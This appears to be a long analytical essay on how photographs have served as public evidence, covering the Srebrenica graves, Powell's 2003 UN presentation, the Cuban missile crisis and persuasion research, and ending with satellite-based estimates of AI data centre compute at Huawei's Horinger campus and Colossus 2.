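Investigators from the tribunal and the American organisation Physicians for Human Rights began exhuming the Nova Kasaba graves on 20 July 1996. Witnesses had described hundreds of killings at each of the sites the investigators opened that year, but by the end of it they had found only about 500 bodies in total, and Newsweek ran the headline "Genocide Without Corpses".

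The investigators then learned that Bosnian Serb forces had reopened many of the graves in September and early October 1995 and trucked the bodies to more remote places. Experts matched soil, cartridge cases and blindfolds from the emptied graves to those in the new ones. In *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic*, the ICTY's 2001 judgement against a Bosnian Serb general, the judges concluded that "increasing international scrutiny" had undoubtedly prompted the reburials. Albright's display was part of that scrutiny, so it may have encouraged the destruction of evidence as well as the search for it.

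By 2000 the tribunal had exhumed 21 graves containing at least 2,028 bodies, with 448 blindfolds and 423 ligatures. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had probably executed between 7,000 and 8,000 men. They also used aerial photographs to confirm survivors' accounts of large crowds at Nova Kasaba on 13 July. ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004) reports that the tribunal's appeal judges unanimously found that the killings were genocide.

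The American charge was therefore right, and the official's estimate of 2,200 to 2,700 bodies in the area was much lower than the eventual total. But the official had also said that the patches in the photograph might hold up to 600 bodies, which was too high. *Update to the Summary of Forensic Evidence* (Janc, 2013), by a former tribunal investigator, lists 33 people identified from one group of graves at Nova Kasaba and 53 from another. Nobody had disturbed these graves, so reburial cannot explain the difference.

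Six hundred was also the number of prisoners the survivor remembered on the field. The official may have assumed that they were all buried nearby, but soldiers moved many of the captured men north and killed them there. The judges added that there had been fighting around Nova Kasaba and that some graves in the area contained few blindfolds or ligatures, so they could not rule out that some of the dead had died in combat.

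In March 1996 Albright visited Branjevo farm, farther north, and gave journalists clearer photographs of a burial there. *Pictures of mass burial released* (Daly, 1996) describes an ordinary ploughed field on 5 July 1995 and, on 17 July, an excavator at work beside a mound of earth and many objects that American officials identified as bodies. Ruez estimated that about 1,200 prisoners were killed at the farm. By 2013 investigators had identified only 140 people from the grave, because Serb forces had emptied it.

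Photographs helped the investigators most when combined with witnesses' accounts. A declassified 1995 cable from the Clinton Library (2026) describes analysts using survivors' reports and U-2 imagery to identify additional probable graves near Zvornik. Ruez's team found a grave with about 150 bodies in the Cerska valley by comparing witnesses' accounts, without aerial pictures. By June 2013 investigators had identified 6,849 of the dead, mostly from DNA.

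### Powell and the comparison with Stevenson

The talk of an "Adlai Stevenson moment" before Powell's speech was understandable, since a senior American with a reputation for moderation was going to the Security Council to contradict another government's denials. PBS (2003) reported that the administration had declassified satellite photographs for the speech. The comparison raised expectations, which Powell tried to lower by writing in the Wall Street Journal two days before he spoke that there would be no "smoking gun".

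Stevenson's son, Adlai Stevenson III, objected to the comparison in the New York Times on 7 February. He argued that his father had been trying to prevent a war, whereas Powell was making the case for one. This argument left open whether Powell's evidence was true.

Besides showing pictures, Powell played recordings of intercepted conversations and quoted defectors. The White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), marks roughly where each slide appeared. Before showing the satellite images, he warned that they were "hard for the average person to interpret, hard for me", and said he would explain what specialists saw in them.

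### The bunkers at Taji

Powell began with an ammunition depot at Taji, north of Baghdad. The first image showed 15 bunkers, with red outlines around four that Powell said held chemical munitions. A close-up of one bunker showed a small building and a truck. Powell said the building housed special guards and equipment for detecting leaks, and the truck was a "decontamination vehicle in case something goes wrong". He called both "signature" items, meaning that analysts had learned to associate them with chemical weapons.

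Next to this, Powell showed an image of two of the bunkers taken on 22 December 2002. The truck and some tents had gone, and UN inspectors' vehicles were arriving. The inspectors found nothing. Powell took this as a sign that Iraq had cleaned the site and might have known they were coming.

The images showed bunkers, a building and a truck that was later absent, but no chemical weapon, so the whole argument depended on what the truck was for. Powell treated the truck's presence as evidence of chemical weapons and its absence as evidence that Iraq had moved them, which made the claim hard to disprove. A truck doing routine work at an ordinary depot would also come and go.

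Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, replied in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He commented on only one of Powell's examples of Iraq cleaning up sites, the trucks at the munitions depot. He said Iraq had declared the site and would certainly have expected an inspection. The two images were taken several weeks apart, and the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". His inspectors had made more than 400 visits without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about any of them in advance.

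Blix had given an innocent explanation that fitted the pictures as well as Powell's account did, but he did not say that the truck was harmless or that Iraq had no chemical weapons. He told the Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent remained unaccounted for, and that it should neither assume that the agent existed nor rule it out.

### Trucks, bulldozed ground and a test stand

Powell's next images showed vehicles at three other sites shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002: a cargo truck at a missile site on 10 November, a line of trucks at a facility connected with biological research on 25 November, and five trucks and a crane at another missile site. He said analysts had seen similar "house cleaning" at nearly 30 sites, but admitted, "We don't know precisely what Iraq was moving." Blix did not discuss these three images, but he said inspections based on intelligence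 had sometimes turned up conventional weapons, and that Iraq was moving such weapons around the country.

Powell showed photographs of another site, which he called al-Moussaid, usually spelled al-Musayyib. In one from May 2002, cargo vehicles stood near what he again called a decontamination vehicle. By July bulldozers had scraped the ground, which he said was an attempt to remove traces of chemical weapons. He also said that a human source, whom the delegates could not question, had confirmed that chemical weapons were moved at the site at that time.

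The clearest comparison was between two stands for testing missile engines. The new one was visibly larger, with an exhaust vent that Powell said was five times longer than the old one's. He said the stand was "clearly intended" for missiles that could fly 1,200 kilometres, far beyond the 150 kilometres the Council allowed Iraq. Blix's experts agreed that it could test engines more powerful than those Iraq was using. But Iraq had declared the stand, and Blix said nobody had yet connected it with a forbidden activity, so the photograph was much stronger evidence of the stand's capability than of Iraq's intentions.

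Powell also showed an overhead image of a camp in north-eastern Iraq where he said a terrorist network was teaching people to make ricin, a poison. Nobody could identify a poison from such an image. Powell acknowledged that the area was outside Saddam Hussein's control. Three days later the militants there let in foreign journalists, including Luke Harding of the Observer, who saw run-down buildings and no laboratory. The militants had had time to prepare, so his visit did not rule out that someone had made poison there.

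Powell had no photograph to support his most alarming claim, that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks and railway wagons, so he showed drawings based on informants' descriptions.

### Who changed their minds

Powell's speech impressed many American commentators, and the Washington Post headlined its editorial the next day "Irrefutable". Public opinion changed less. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who favoured sending ground troops to remove Saddam Hussein was 52 percent in late January, 58 percent just before the speech and 63 percent in the first poll after it, on 7–9 February. By 17–19 February it had fallen to 59 percent.

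Support for an invasion rose five points immediately after Powell's speech, only slightly more than chance could produce between two samples of about a thousand people. It had already risen six points in the week before he spoke. The speech may have persuaded some Americans, but most supporters had made up their minds earlier, and much of the increase disappeared within two weeks.

The governments that opposed an early war did not change their position. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, the foreign ministers of China, Russia and France still wanted the inspectors to have more time. The UN (2003) reported that France proposed strengthening the inspections. Britain, Spain and Bulgaria again sided with Washington. In a letter of 19 February, Aldouri (2003), Iraq's UN ambassador, called Powell's allegations fabrications and complained that he was given seven minutes to answer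 a 90-minute presentation.

The United States, Britain and Spain later proposed a resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final chance to disarm. Powell's evidence had not won over the Council, and they withdrew the resolution on 17 March without a vote because they could not get enough support. The US-led invasion began three days later without the Council's approval.

### What searchers found in Iraq

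The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main report in the autumn of 2004. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. The few chemical munitions it recovered were old. It examined al-Musayyib in detail and found no chemical weapons activity there. Powell was closer to the truth about missiles, since the group judged that Saddam Hussein intended to rebuild long-range ones.

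The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that much of the information the CIA supplied or approved for Powell's speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect". According to its report, State Department intelligence analysts reviewed a draft on 31 January 2003 and pointed out that the decontamination vehicles were water trucks, which could have legitimate uses. They added that crews moving conventional explosives commonly kept a water truck nearby as a fire precaution. Powell still described decontamination vehicles in the speech and did not mention the analysts' explanation.

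Jørn Siljeholm, a Norwegian UN inspector in Iraq, had reached a similar conclusion. He told the Associated Press in March 2003 that whenever American intelligence led his colleagues to supposed decontamination vehicles, they found water trucks or fire engines.

In March 2005 the WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, found that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It criticised analysts for relying too heavily on the trucks and found that they had misinterpreted the growing number of suspicious movements. The United States had begun photographing the suspected sites much more often in 2002, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if Iraq had not been moving more of them.

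The commission also found that the main informant on the mobile factories, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, had made up his story. Powell's speech had cited three other sources in support, but American military intelligence had already labelled one of them a fabricator.

### How soon someone could check

Two days after Stevenson's display in 1962, Khrushchev confirmed its main claim by publicly offering to remove the weapons. The Bosnian Serbs admitted nothing in 1995, and they controlled the graves. Rohde needed six days and some luck to find the bones, and investigators could not exhume the site until nearly a year after Albright spoke.

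Iraq was the easiest of the three to check, because inspectors were already working there. They had visited Taji six weeks before Powell's speech. On 14 February, nine days after the speech, Blix told the Council that disarmament through inspection "could still be short" if Iraq cooperated immediately and fully. The inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the invasion, with their work unfinished. The Iraq Survey Group's main report came out more than eighteen months later.

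## Why the photographs were believed

An untrained person could make out very little in a photograph of a missile site taken from 70,000 feet, and several of the leaders who accepted the American claim in October 1962 barely looked at the pictures. They may have believed the claim because people trust a photograph as a physical trace of what was in front of the camera, or because they trusted the people who showed them the pictures. Soviet and Cuban behaviour may also have confirmed the claim. Or the claim may have been convincing in itself, because it was specific, matched what people already feared and, if untrue, would soon have been exposed as false.

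### The picture and its caption

An unaltered photograph is good evidence of shapes and positions. Anyone can write that there is a trailer in a field, but a camera can photograph one only if something of that shape is there. The photograph does not establish where the field is, when the aircraft flew over it, what the trailer holds or who owns it. In October 1962 those facts came from a caption or from an official standing beside the picture.

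A real photograph can have a false caption. The bomber in Stevenson's 1961 picture had Cuban markings but did not belong to Castro. Powell's satellite images showed real trucks, which he mistakenly called decontamination vehicles.

On 16 October 1962, CIA experts showed the first photographs to the President's advisers, using charts and pointers. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, examined the pictures carefully and saw what might have been "the clearing of a field for a farm" or the basement of a house. "I, for one, had to take their word for it," he wrote in *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous memoir. He was relieved to hear later that virtually everyone at the meeting, including the President, had reacted the same way. A few days after the meeting, when Soviet crews had done more work on the site, the President said it looked like a football field.

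Sherman Kent, who briefed de Gaulle, points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* that viewers recognised what they had seen before. Some of them knew aerial photographs of Soviet bases in East Germany, so they could tell one type of MiG fighter from another on a Cuban airfield and recognise the six-pointed star that Soviet crews laid out around their anti-aircraft missiles. The pictures of the longer-range missile sites mattered most but were the hardest to read. An amateur could see long cylinders and things like oil trucks, but had to take "virtually everything on faith". Kent gives the example of a shape like a big tent, which was an air-conditioned shelter where crews checked the missiles.

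Whether people believed the photographs seems to have depended little on what they could see in them. Macmillan and de Gaulle had the best prints, but Macmillan looked at them for only a few seconds, and de Gaulle had made up his mind before he saw them. The North Atlantic Council accepted the claim after seeing only a map, and most Latin American governments seem to have voted without any pictures. Newspaper readers had the worst copies, and their doubts faded anyway. What people could see probably mattered most in the Security Council, where Stevenson showed earlier and later views of the same field and even a layman could tell that something had changed.

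### Kent's explanation

According to Kent, belief passed along a chain of people. Only the photo interpreters could identify the missile sites in the photographs, and they convinced their director, Arthur Lundahl. When the President asked whether these were really offensive missile sites, Lundahl answered that he was as sure "as a photointerpreter can be sure of anything". The President knew that earlier interpretations had been accurate, and he accepted this one.

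In Kent's view, Macmillan and de Gaulle relied on their trust in the envoys, and above all in the President who had sent them, rather than on their own judgment of the photographs. They decided that the President was not "playing games with them". Officials a little below them reacted in much the same way. The public had only what Kent calls "appallingly deficient copies". He thought most people who cared about such things must have looked at these copies and concluded that their leaders had acted on solid evidence. Kent concluded that an unprecedented number of people had relied on the word of very few.

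Adenauer's behaviour fits this account. Acheson went to Bonn on 23 October and talked to him for two hours, and Kent notes that neither the official record nor Acheson's recollection of the meeting mentions the photographs. But Adenauer had seen them the evening before, so he may have had no more questions about them.

Only the interpreters in Kent's chain had examined the evidence closely, so agreement among Kennedy, Macmillan and de Gaulle added little to the case for the missiles. If the interpreters had been wrong, all three leaders would have been wrong too. Something similar happened in 2003, when analysts misread water trucks and Powell repeated their mistake. Trust can explain why people believe a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

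Kent was also writing for colleagues in a secret intelligence journal, and his conclusion flattered the interpreters. His argument was weakest about the general public, because he inferred from the lack of political trouble that few people felt deceived. Some may have had doubts and kept quiet, particularly as Khrushchev publicly offered to remove the weapons only three days after the pictures appeared in the London papers.

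### The sceptics who asked for pictures

Kennedy's word was enough for Macmillan, but not for the British newspapers, Gaitskell, Fontaine or, at first, Diefenbaker. Most of these doubters were persuaded after they looked at the photographs, so trust in leaders cannot be the whole explanation.

Kent answered this by distinguishing the leaders, who had to satisfy only themselves, from "those who spoke for others" and needed proof they could pass on. Macmillan's private secretary, who was worried about the British public, fits the second group, and Diefenbaker, who made a note about presenting proof to the United Nations, may fit it too. But Gaitskell had doubts of his own, and Fontaine seems to have had them as well, although he wrote for others.

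In London, newspapers were sceptical after Kennedy's speech alone, and some journalists who had only the edited prints muttered about forgery. Reporters who saw the prints and heard Cooper explain them seemed convinced. The comparison is rough because the groups were different, but the pictures and the explanation appear to have been more convincing together than either was alone.

A photograph can help convince people who cannot interpret it, most likely because a government that releases it also exposes it to experts who can. The Air Ministry's interpreters or Soviet missile specialists could have said that the shapes were wrong. Even a layman can notice that no expert has found fault with a photograph. This makes Kent's theory more plausible, because it gives people a reason to trust the interpreters beyond their reputation. The explanation applies less well to the newspaper copies, which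 were too blurred for an expert to check and had lost their place names.

### What the Soviet Union and Cuba did

Castro's complaint about American flights helped to persuade Fontaine because it did not come from Washington. Soviet evasions also helped, because a government with no missiles in Cuba could have said so plainly and invited neutral inspectors. American officials cited the lack of a denial both to the Brazilians and in the Security Council.

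However, evasion is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Moscow may not have told Zorin about the missiles. Cuba had been invaded eighteen months earlier and had good reason to keep foreigners away from its defences, whatever they contained. Audiences also do not reliably treat cooperation as a sign of innocence. In 2003 Iraq denied having forbidden weapons and let inspectors in, as an innocent government would, yet most Americans in the Gallup polls still favoured an invasion. Iraq's cooperation was less convincing because it had deceived inspectors in the 1990s.

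Later confirmation can explain why the doubts did not return, but it cannot explain why the claim was believed at first. Macmillan, de Gaulle and Adenauer accepted it on Monday 22 October, before Castro's complaints or Zorin's evasions. The Organization of American States voted on Tuesday. Khrushchev privately admitted to an American businessman on Wednesday that the missiles existed, but he did not publicly offer to remove the weapons until Saturday.

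The photographs are remembered as overwhelming evidence partly because Khrushchev later confirmed the missiles were there by agreeing to remove them. Two senior officials had briefly wondered whether the sites were mock-ups. If they had been, Stevenson would have shown the UN misleading photographs for a second time, having unknowingly done so in 1961.

### Whether a false claim would have survived

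Stevenson named villages, gave dates and counted trailers. His opponents could have refuted any of these details if they were false, but Zorin refuted none of them. Details are a good reason to believe a claim only if someone can check them. Powell was just as specific when he identified four bunkers at Taji, and he impressed many American commentators even though UN inspectors had already been there and found nothing.

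The claim also matched some audiences' existing fears. It did not surprise Adenauer, and the foreign ministers of the American republics were discussing Soviet intervention in Cuba twelve days before the U-2 found the missiles. Many British journalists found the claim harder to believe because it fitted a different suspicion, that an American president was looking for votes two weeks before an election. Fear of Iraq made false claims easier to accept in 2003, so a claim's fit with what people already believe is poor evidence that it is true.

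A stronger argument is that Kennedy would have been foolish to lie. His navy was about to stop Soviet ships, and his ambassador was asking for UN observers, who would have exposed a fake. But governments do tell lies that are easy to expose, as the CIA did in 1961 when it presented reporters with a bomber that had supposedly just attacked Cuba, although its guns had not been fired.

The argument also does not rule out an honest mistake, because people who are sincerely wrong expect an inspection to prove them right. Fontaine's first column had raised the possibility that American intelligence had made an error. Kennedy's good character was not evidence against such an error. Better evidence could have come from a second team of interpreters or from the low-level flights of 23 October, whose pictures showed individual vehicles.

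### Experiments on pictures and belief

Psychologists have tested whether a picture that proves nothing still makes a claim more believable. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other half "This famous person is dead". Some names appeared with a photograph of the person at work, which could not show whether the person was still alive.

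The photographs made students more inclined to answer "true", mainly when they did not know the person's name. This happened with 92 students in New Zealand and again with 48 in Canada. The pictures accounted for about 5 percent of the relevant variation in answers in the first group and 19 percent in the second. The same photograph raised belief in either claim, that the person was alive or that the person was dead. In another experiment, 70 students judged general-knowledge claims, such as one about the evolutionary family of macadamia nuts. A photograph of the nuts made the claim seem truer, and the effect was clearest for hard questions.

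In a further experiment with 54 students, Newman and colleagues replaced the photographs with short descriptions, such as a man's hair colour and occupation. The descriptions increased belief in the claims about as much as the photographs had, which suggests that the earlier results were not due to people trusting what they can see. The researchers suggest that any related detail makes a claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is true. If so, photographs have no special authority as physical traces, and they can make even false captions more believable.

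Later work found limits to the effect. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, repeated the result several times but found that it depended on how people came to make the judgement. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, cite a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations from earlier studies. They add that it appears only when the same person judges some claims with pictures and others without. This condition may have held in October 1962, when the American claim came with photographs and the Soviet denials did not.

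Nadarevic and colleagues also compared pictures with sources directly. In their first experiment, 87 Norwegian students rated 60 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The average rating was 4.36 for statements from an expert source such as a university, 4.06 for those with no source and 3.73 for those from an unqualified person. The average was 4.06 with a picture and 4.04 without one. Two more experiments, with 91 Norwegian and 64 German participants, also found a clear effect of the source and none of the picture. This is the best laboratory support for Kent, though the pictures only illustrated the statements and the participants could not question the source.

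In the second and third experiments, people also rated statements as truer if they had seen them before. Across the 182 studies and 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the estimated effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the average effect for photographs. The delegates had been hearing about the missiles for three days when Stevenson set up his easel.

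Brain scans are a closer parallel to the missile photographs, since a layman needs an expert to read either. In a well-known 2008 study, two psychologists reported that people agreed more with a news article about using brain scans to detect lies when it included a picture of a brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original ones, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study alone.

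Michael and colleagues suggest that a technical image may mean no more than an ink blot to someone who cannot connect it with anything familiar. Robert Kennedy had much the same experience with the first photographs of San Cristóbal. The researchers also repeated a study of written explanations, in which adding neuroscience language to bad explanations raised their satisfaction ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but here too the expert's words seem to have had more effect than the picture.

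MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two experiments with 7,609 Americans, who watched political advertisements or videos about Covid-19, read transcripts of them, or received nothing. People were modestly more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read a transcript. But video's advantage over text was only a third as large for changes in attitudes and behaviour. Similarly, Gaitskell accepted that the missiles were in Cuba but went on arguing about Turkey.

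None of these experiments reproduces a crisis. Most participants in the photograph experiments were students making quick judgements about things that did not affect them, and the pictures provided no evidence. The missile photographs were the evidence, and de Gaulle and Diefenbaker had time to study them and an expert to question. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* argues that an image's influence probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether the audience is motivated and able to think about it. The small effects of decorative pictures are therefore a better guide to how someone glancing at a newspaper would react than to how a head of government would react after studying the photographs with a reading glass. The finding about sources may apply better to the crisis, since both Macmillan and the sceptical journalists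 plainly considered who was making the claim.

### The same accusation from two accusers

A more recent experiment comes closer to the position of the uncommitted governments in 1962. For *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, Turkey and South Africa in October 2024. Without being shown any evidence, some read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes in Ukraine, others read that the International Criminal Court had done so, and a control group read only that Russia had invaded.

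Chaudoin and Lim start from a simple model. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that the accused is guilty, and expects the accuser to be right a proportion *a* of the time. After hearing the accusation, that person should believe in guilt with probability

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

Someone who thinks a charge is 60 percent likely to be true, and expects the accuser to be right 90 percent of the time, should become about 93 percent confident after hearing the accusation. If they expect the accuser to be right only 40 percent of the time, the accusation is evidence against the charge, and their confidence should drop to 50 percent.

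The survey results broadly followed this pattern. Overall, the American accusation slightly reduced belief in Russian guilt. Belief fell by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale among people who had thought Russia probably guilty but had little confidence in the United States. The court's accusation had almost no effect overall. It raised belief by about 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, although chance could explain a change that size. The American accusation also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points.

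This supports Kent's emphasis on trust and also explains why trust in Washington could not persuade everyone. Zorin reminded the delegates of the false photograph of 1961 to lower their estimate of *a*. Stevenson could not raise it by insisting that he was honest. He offered to guide a UN team to the sites, which would have given doubtful delegates a source with a higher *a*. But the survey's effects were small, and its respondents had been hearing about the war for more than two years, whereas the news of the missiles was recent.

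By the same formula, a listener who starts at 50 percent and hears a claim from someone who is right 70 percent of the time should move to 70 percent. If an independent source of the same quality confirms the claim, the listener should move to about 84 percent, but a source that only repeats the first should leave the figure at 70. When Fontaine cited the British government's belief in the photographs, he was mostly counting the American claim twice.

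People may also respond to officials who show no photograph and are not named. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that anonymous official statements can increase public support for military action because people infer from them that the action will succeed. This finding concerns support for force, which differs from belief in a factual claim. In 1962 many people believed the missiles were in Cuba and still thought the quarantine too risky.

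### Disclosure as pressure

Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, Israeli scholars of international relations, study what happens to the government whose secret comes out. Their *Coercive Disclosure* (2019) describes Israel's growing use of published intelligence as a means of influence. In a later article, they argue that disclosure can threaten an opponent, limit its freedom of action, force it to change its plans, and bring in other governments and the public to add pressure. Their examples are Israel's campaign against missile production by the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah and Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018.

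The Turkish case shows that this kind of pressure does not require a public display. Turkish intelligence had a recording of the murder and shared a transcript with other intelligence services. CNN published parts of a translation. Turkey had not released the recording itself when Riemer and Sobelman wrote their article.

Khrushchev already knew he had missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy told him on 22 October, without showing a picture, that the Americans knew too. The photographs could therefore put pressure on him only through other people, by making allies and neutral governments less willing to accept his denials. This is the part of the theory that depends on the photographs being believed, and it has the least support in the Soviet records, which show Khrushchev responding mainly to the risk of war.

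Later governments have had mixed results from disclosing intelligence. TIME reports that in 2023 the White House declassified details of a Serbian military build-up near Kosovo as part of an effort to make Serbia back down, after officials edited the material to hide its sources. In *Official public intelligence disclosure as a tool of foreign policy*, Riemer writes that disclosure can help deter or compel an opponent before open war begins, but is no "silver bullet".

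The clearest failure came in Ukraine. The Biden administration released intelligence about Russian plans for months, hoping to prevent an attack, but Russia invaded in February 2022. In *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, Jones (2026) judges that the releases helped to unite NATO and counter Russian disinformation, but that public disclosure has limited power to deter. The claim about Russia's plans was also harder to prove than the one about Cuba, because photographs of troops near a border cannot show that their government has decided to invade.

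Jones also writes that each published report reveals to the opponent which person or organisation the United States is watching, so the opponent can improve its security and make the next report harder to obtain. Stevenson's photographs revealed less, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and already knew what the aircraft was for.

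## What satellite images of AI data centres can show

AI developers train and run their largest models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling. Satellite images of these buildings are the closest counterpart in AI to the U-2 photographs of Cuba. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses satellite images to estimate a site's compute, or processing capacity. In 2026 it published detailed estimates for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest in the world by compute.

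### The evidence on the two sites

Crews began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger data centre in October 2023, after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which dates each stage of construction. By August 2026 Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of the site. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-storey buildings in the campus's three zones, but the northern ones had far fewer cooling towers, the fan-topped units that release heat into the air. AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling.

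Epoch AI then looked for signs that the four buildings were running. In one image, vapour seemed to hang over a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" appeared around the fans because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three buildings had shown such signs by August. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice of a completion filing around 23 September, and allowed three more months to install servers.

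The Horinger estimate also needed information that no satellite could supply. Epoch AI used its own estimates of Huawei's chip sales, Huawei's documents about its servers, and a reported figure for how full the district's server racks were.

Colossus 2 was easier to assess because its owner had disclosed how many chips it held. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on satellite and drone images, but its chip numbers come from SpaceX's S-1, the disclosure a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The S-1 gives about 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 megawatts (MW) for the first cluster. An image from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI calculated could support 200 MW, close to the S-1 figure.

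The images mattered more for the latest expansion, because the S-1 described at least 220,000 more processors only as the next phase. By mid-June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of computing equipment and enough gas turbines for about 900 MW. Epoch AI concluded that the company had finished the expansion and put the site's capacity at 946 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

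Musk's statements had been less reliable than the filing. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image published by Epoch AI showed cooling for only 350 MW. Images are much better evidence of what a company has built than of what it will build. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site's total power, including cooling, would pass a gigawatt in February. According to Epoch AI's later figures, this happened between the April and June images.

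The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found a similar mismatch between an announcement and satellite images in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows large areas of bare ground where the foundations should have been, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone planning around the announcement would have been wrong by months.

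### From cooling equipment to compute

The first step is to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its model uses the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of each unit. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, which serve much the same purpose as the pictures of Moscow parades did for analysts in 1962. It then calculates

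IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site states a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so

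144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW.

Results are rarely this good. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's results only with another estimate, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. Epoch AI had also used the same reference cases to adjust the model, so they are not a fully independent test. It calculates that an IT power estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

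An interpreter can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which work differently. The size of the error made it easy to catch, but a smaller one might have gone unnoticed.

At Horinger, the cooling model gives 286 MW for the four buildings. Epoch AI multiplies this by the reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent to get roughly 217 MW. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW.

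The images are little help in working out which chips use this power, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives about 1,500 watts per chip, including a share of the power for the rest of the server and the network.

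To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000,

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000.

The error in the power estimate carries through to this figure. The 80 percent range, a factor of 1.4 either way, is 121 to 238 MW, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if Epoch AI is right about the chips. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range is about 53,000 to 125,000. Cottier and Bye's published 90 percent range is wider, at 36,000 to 141,000, presumably because they were also unsure about the chips and how full the racks were.

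Huawei's campus at Wuhu shows how much an estimate of compute can depend on which chips a site is assumed to hold. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimate of the power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI made the cut because it now assumed a mixture of four chip types, including 83,600 Nvidia H20s, rather than about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs.

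The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for three sites, including Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |

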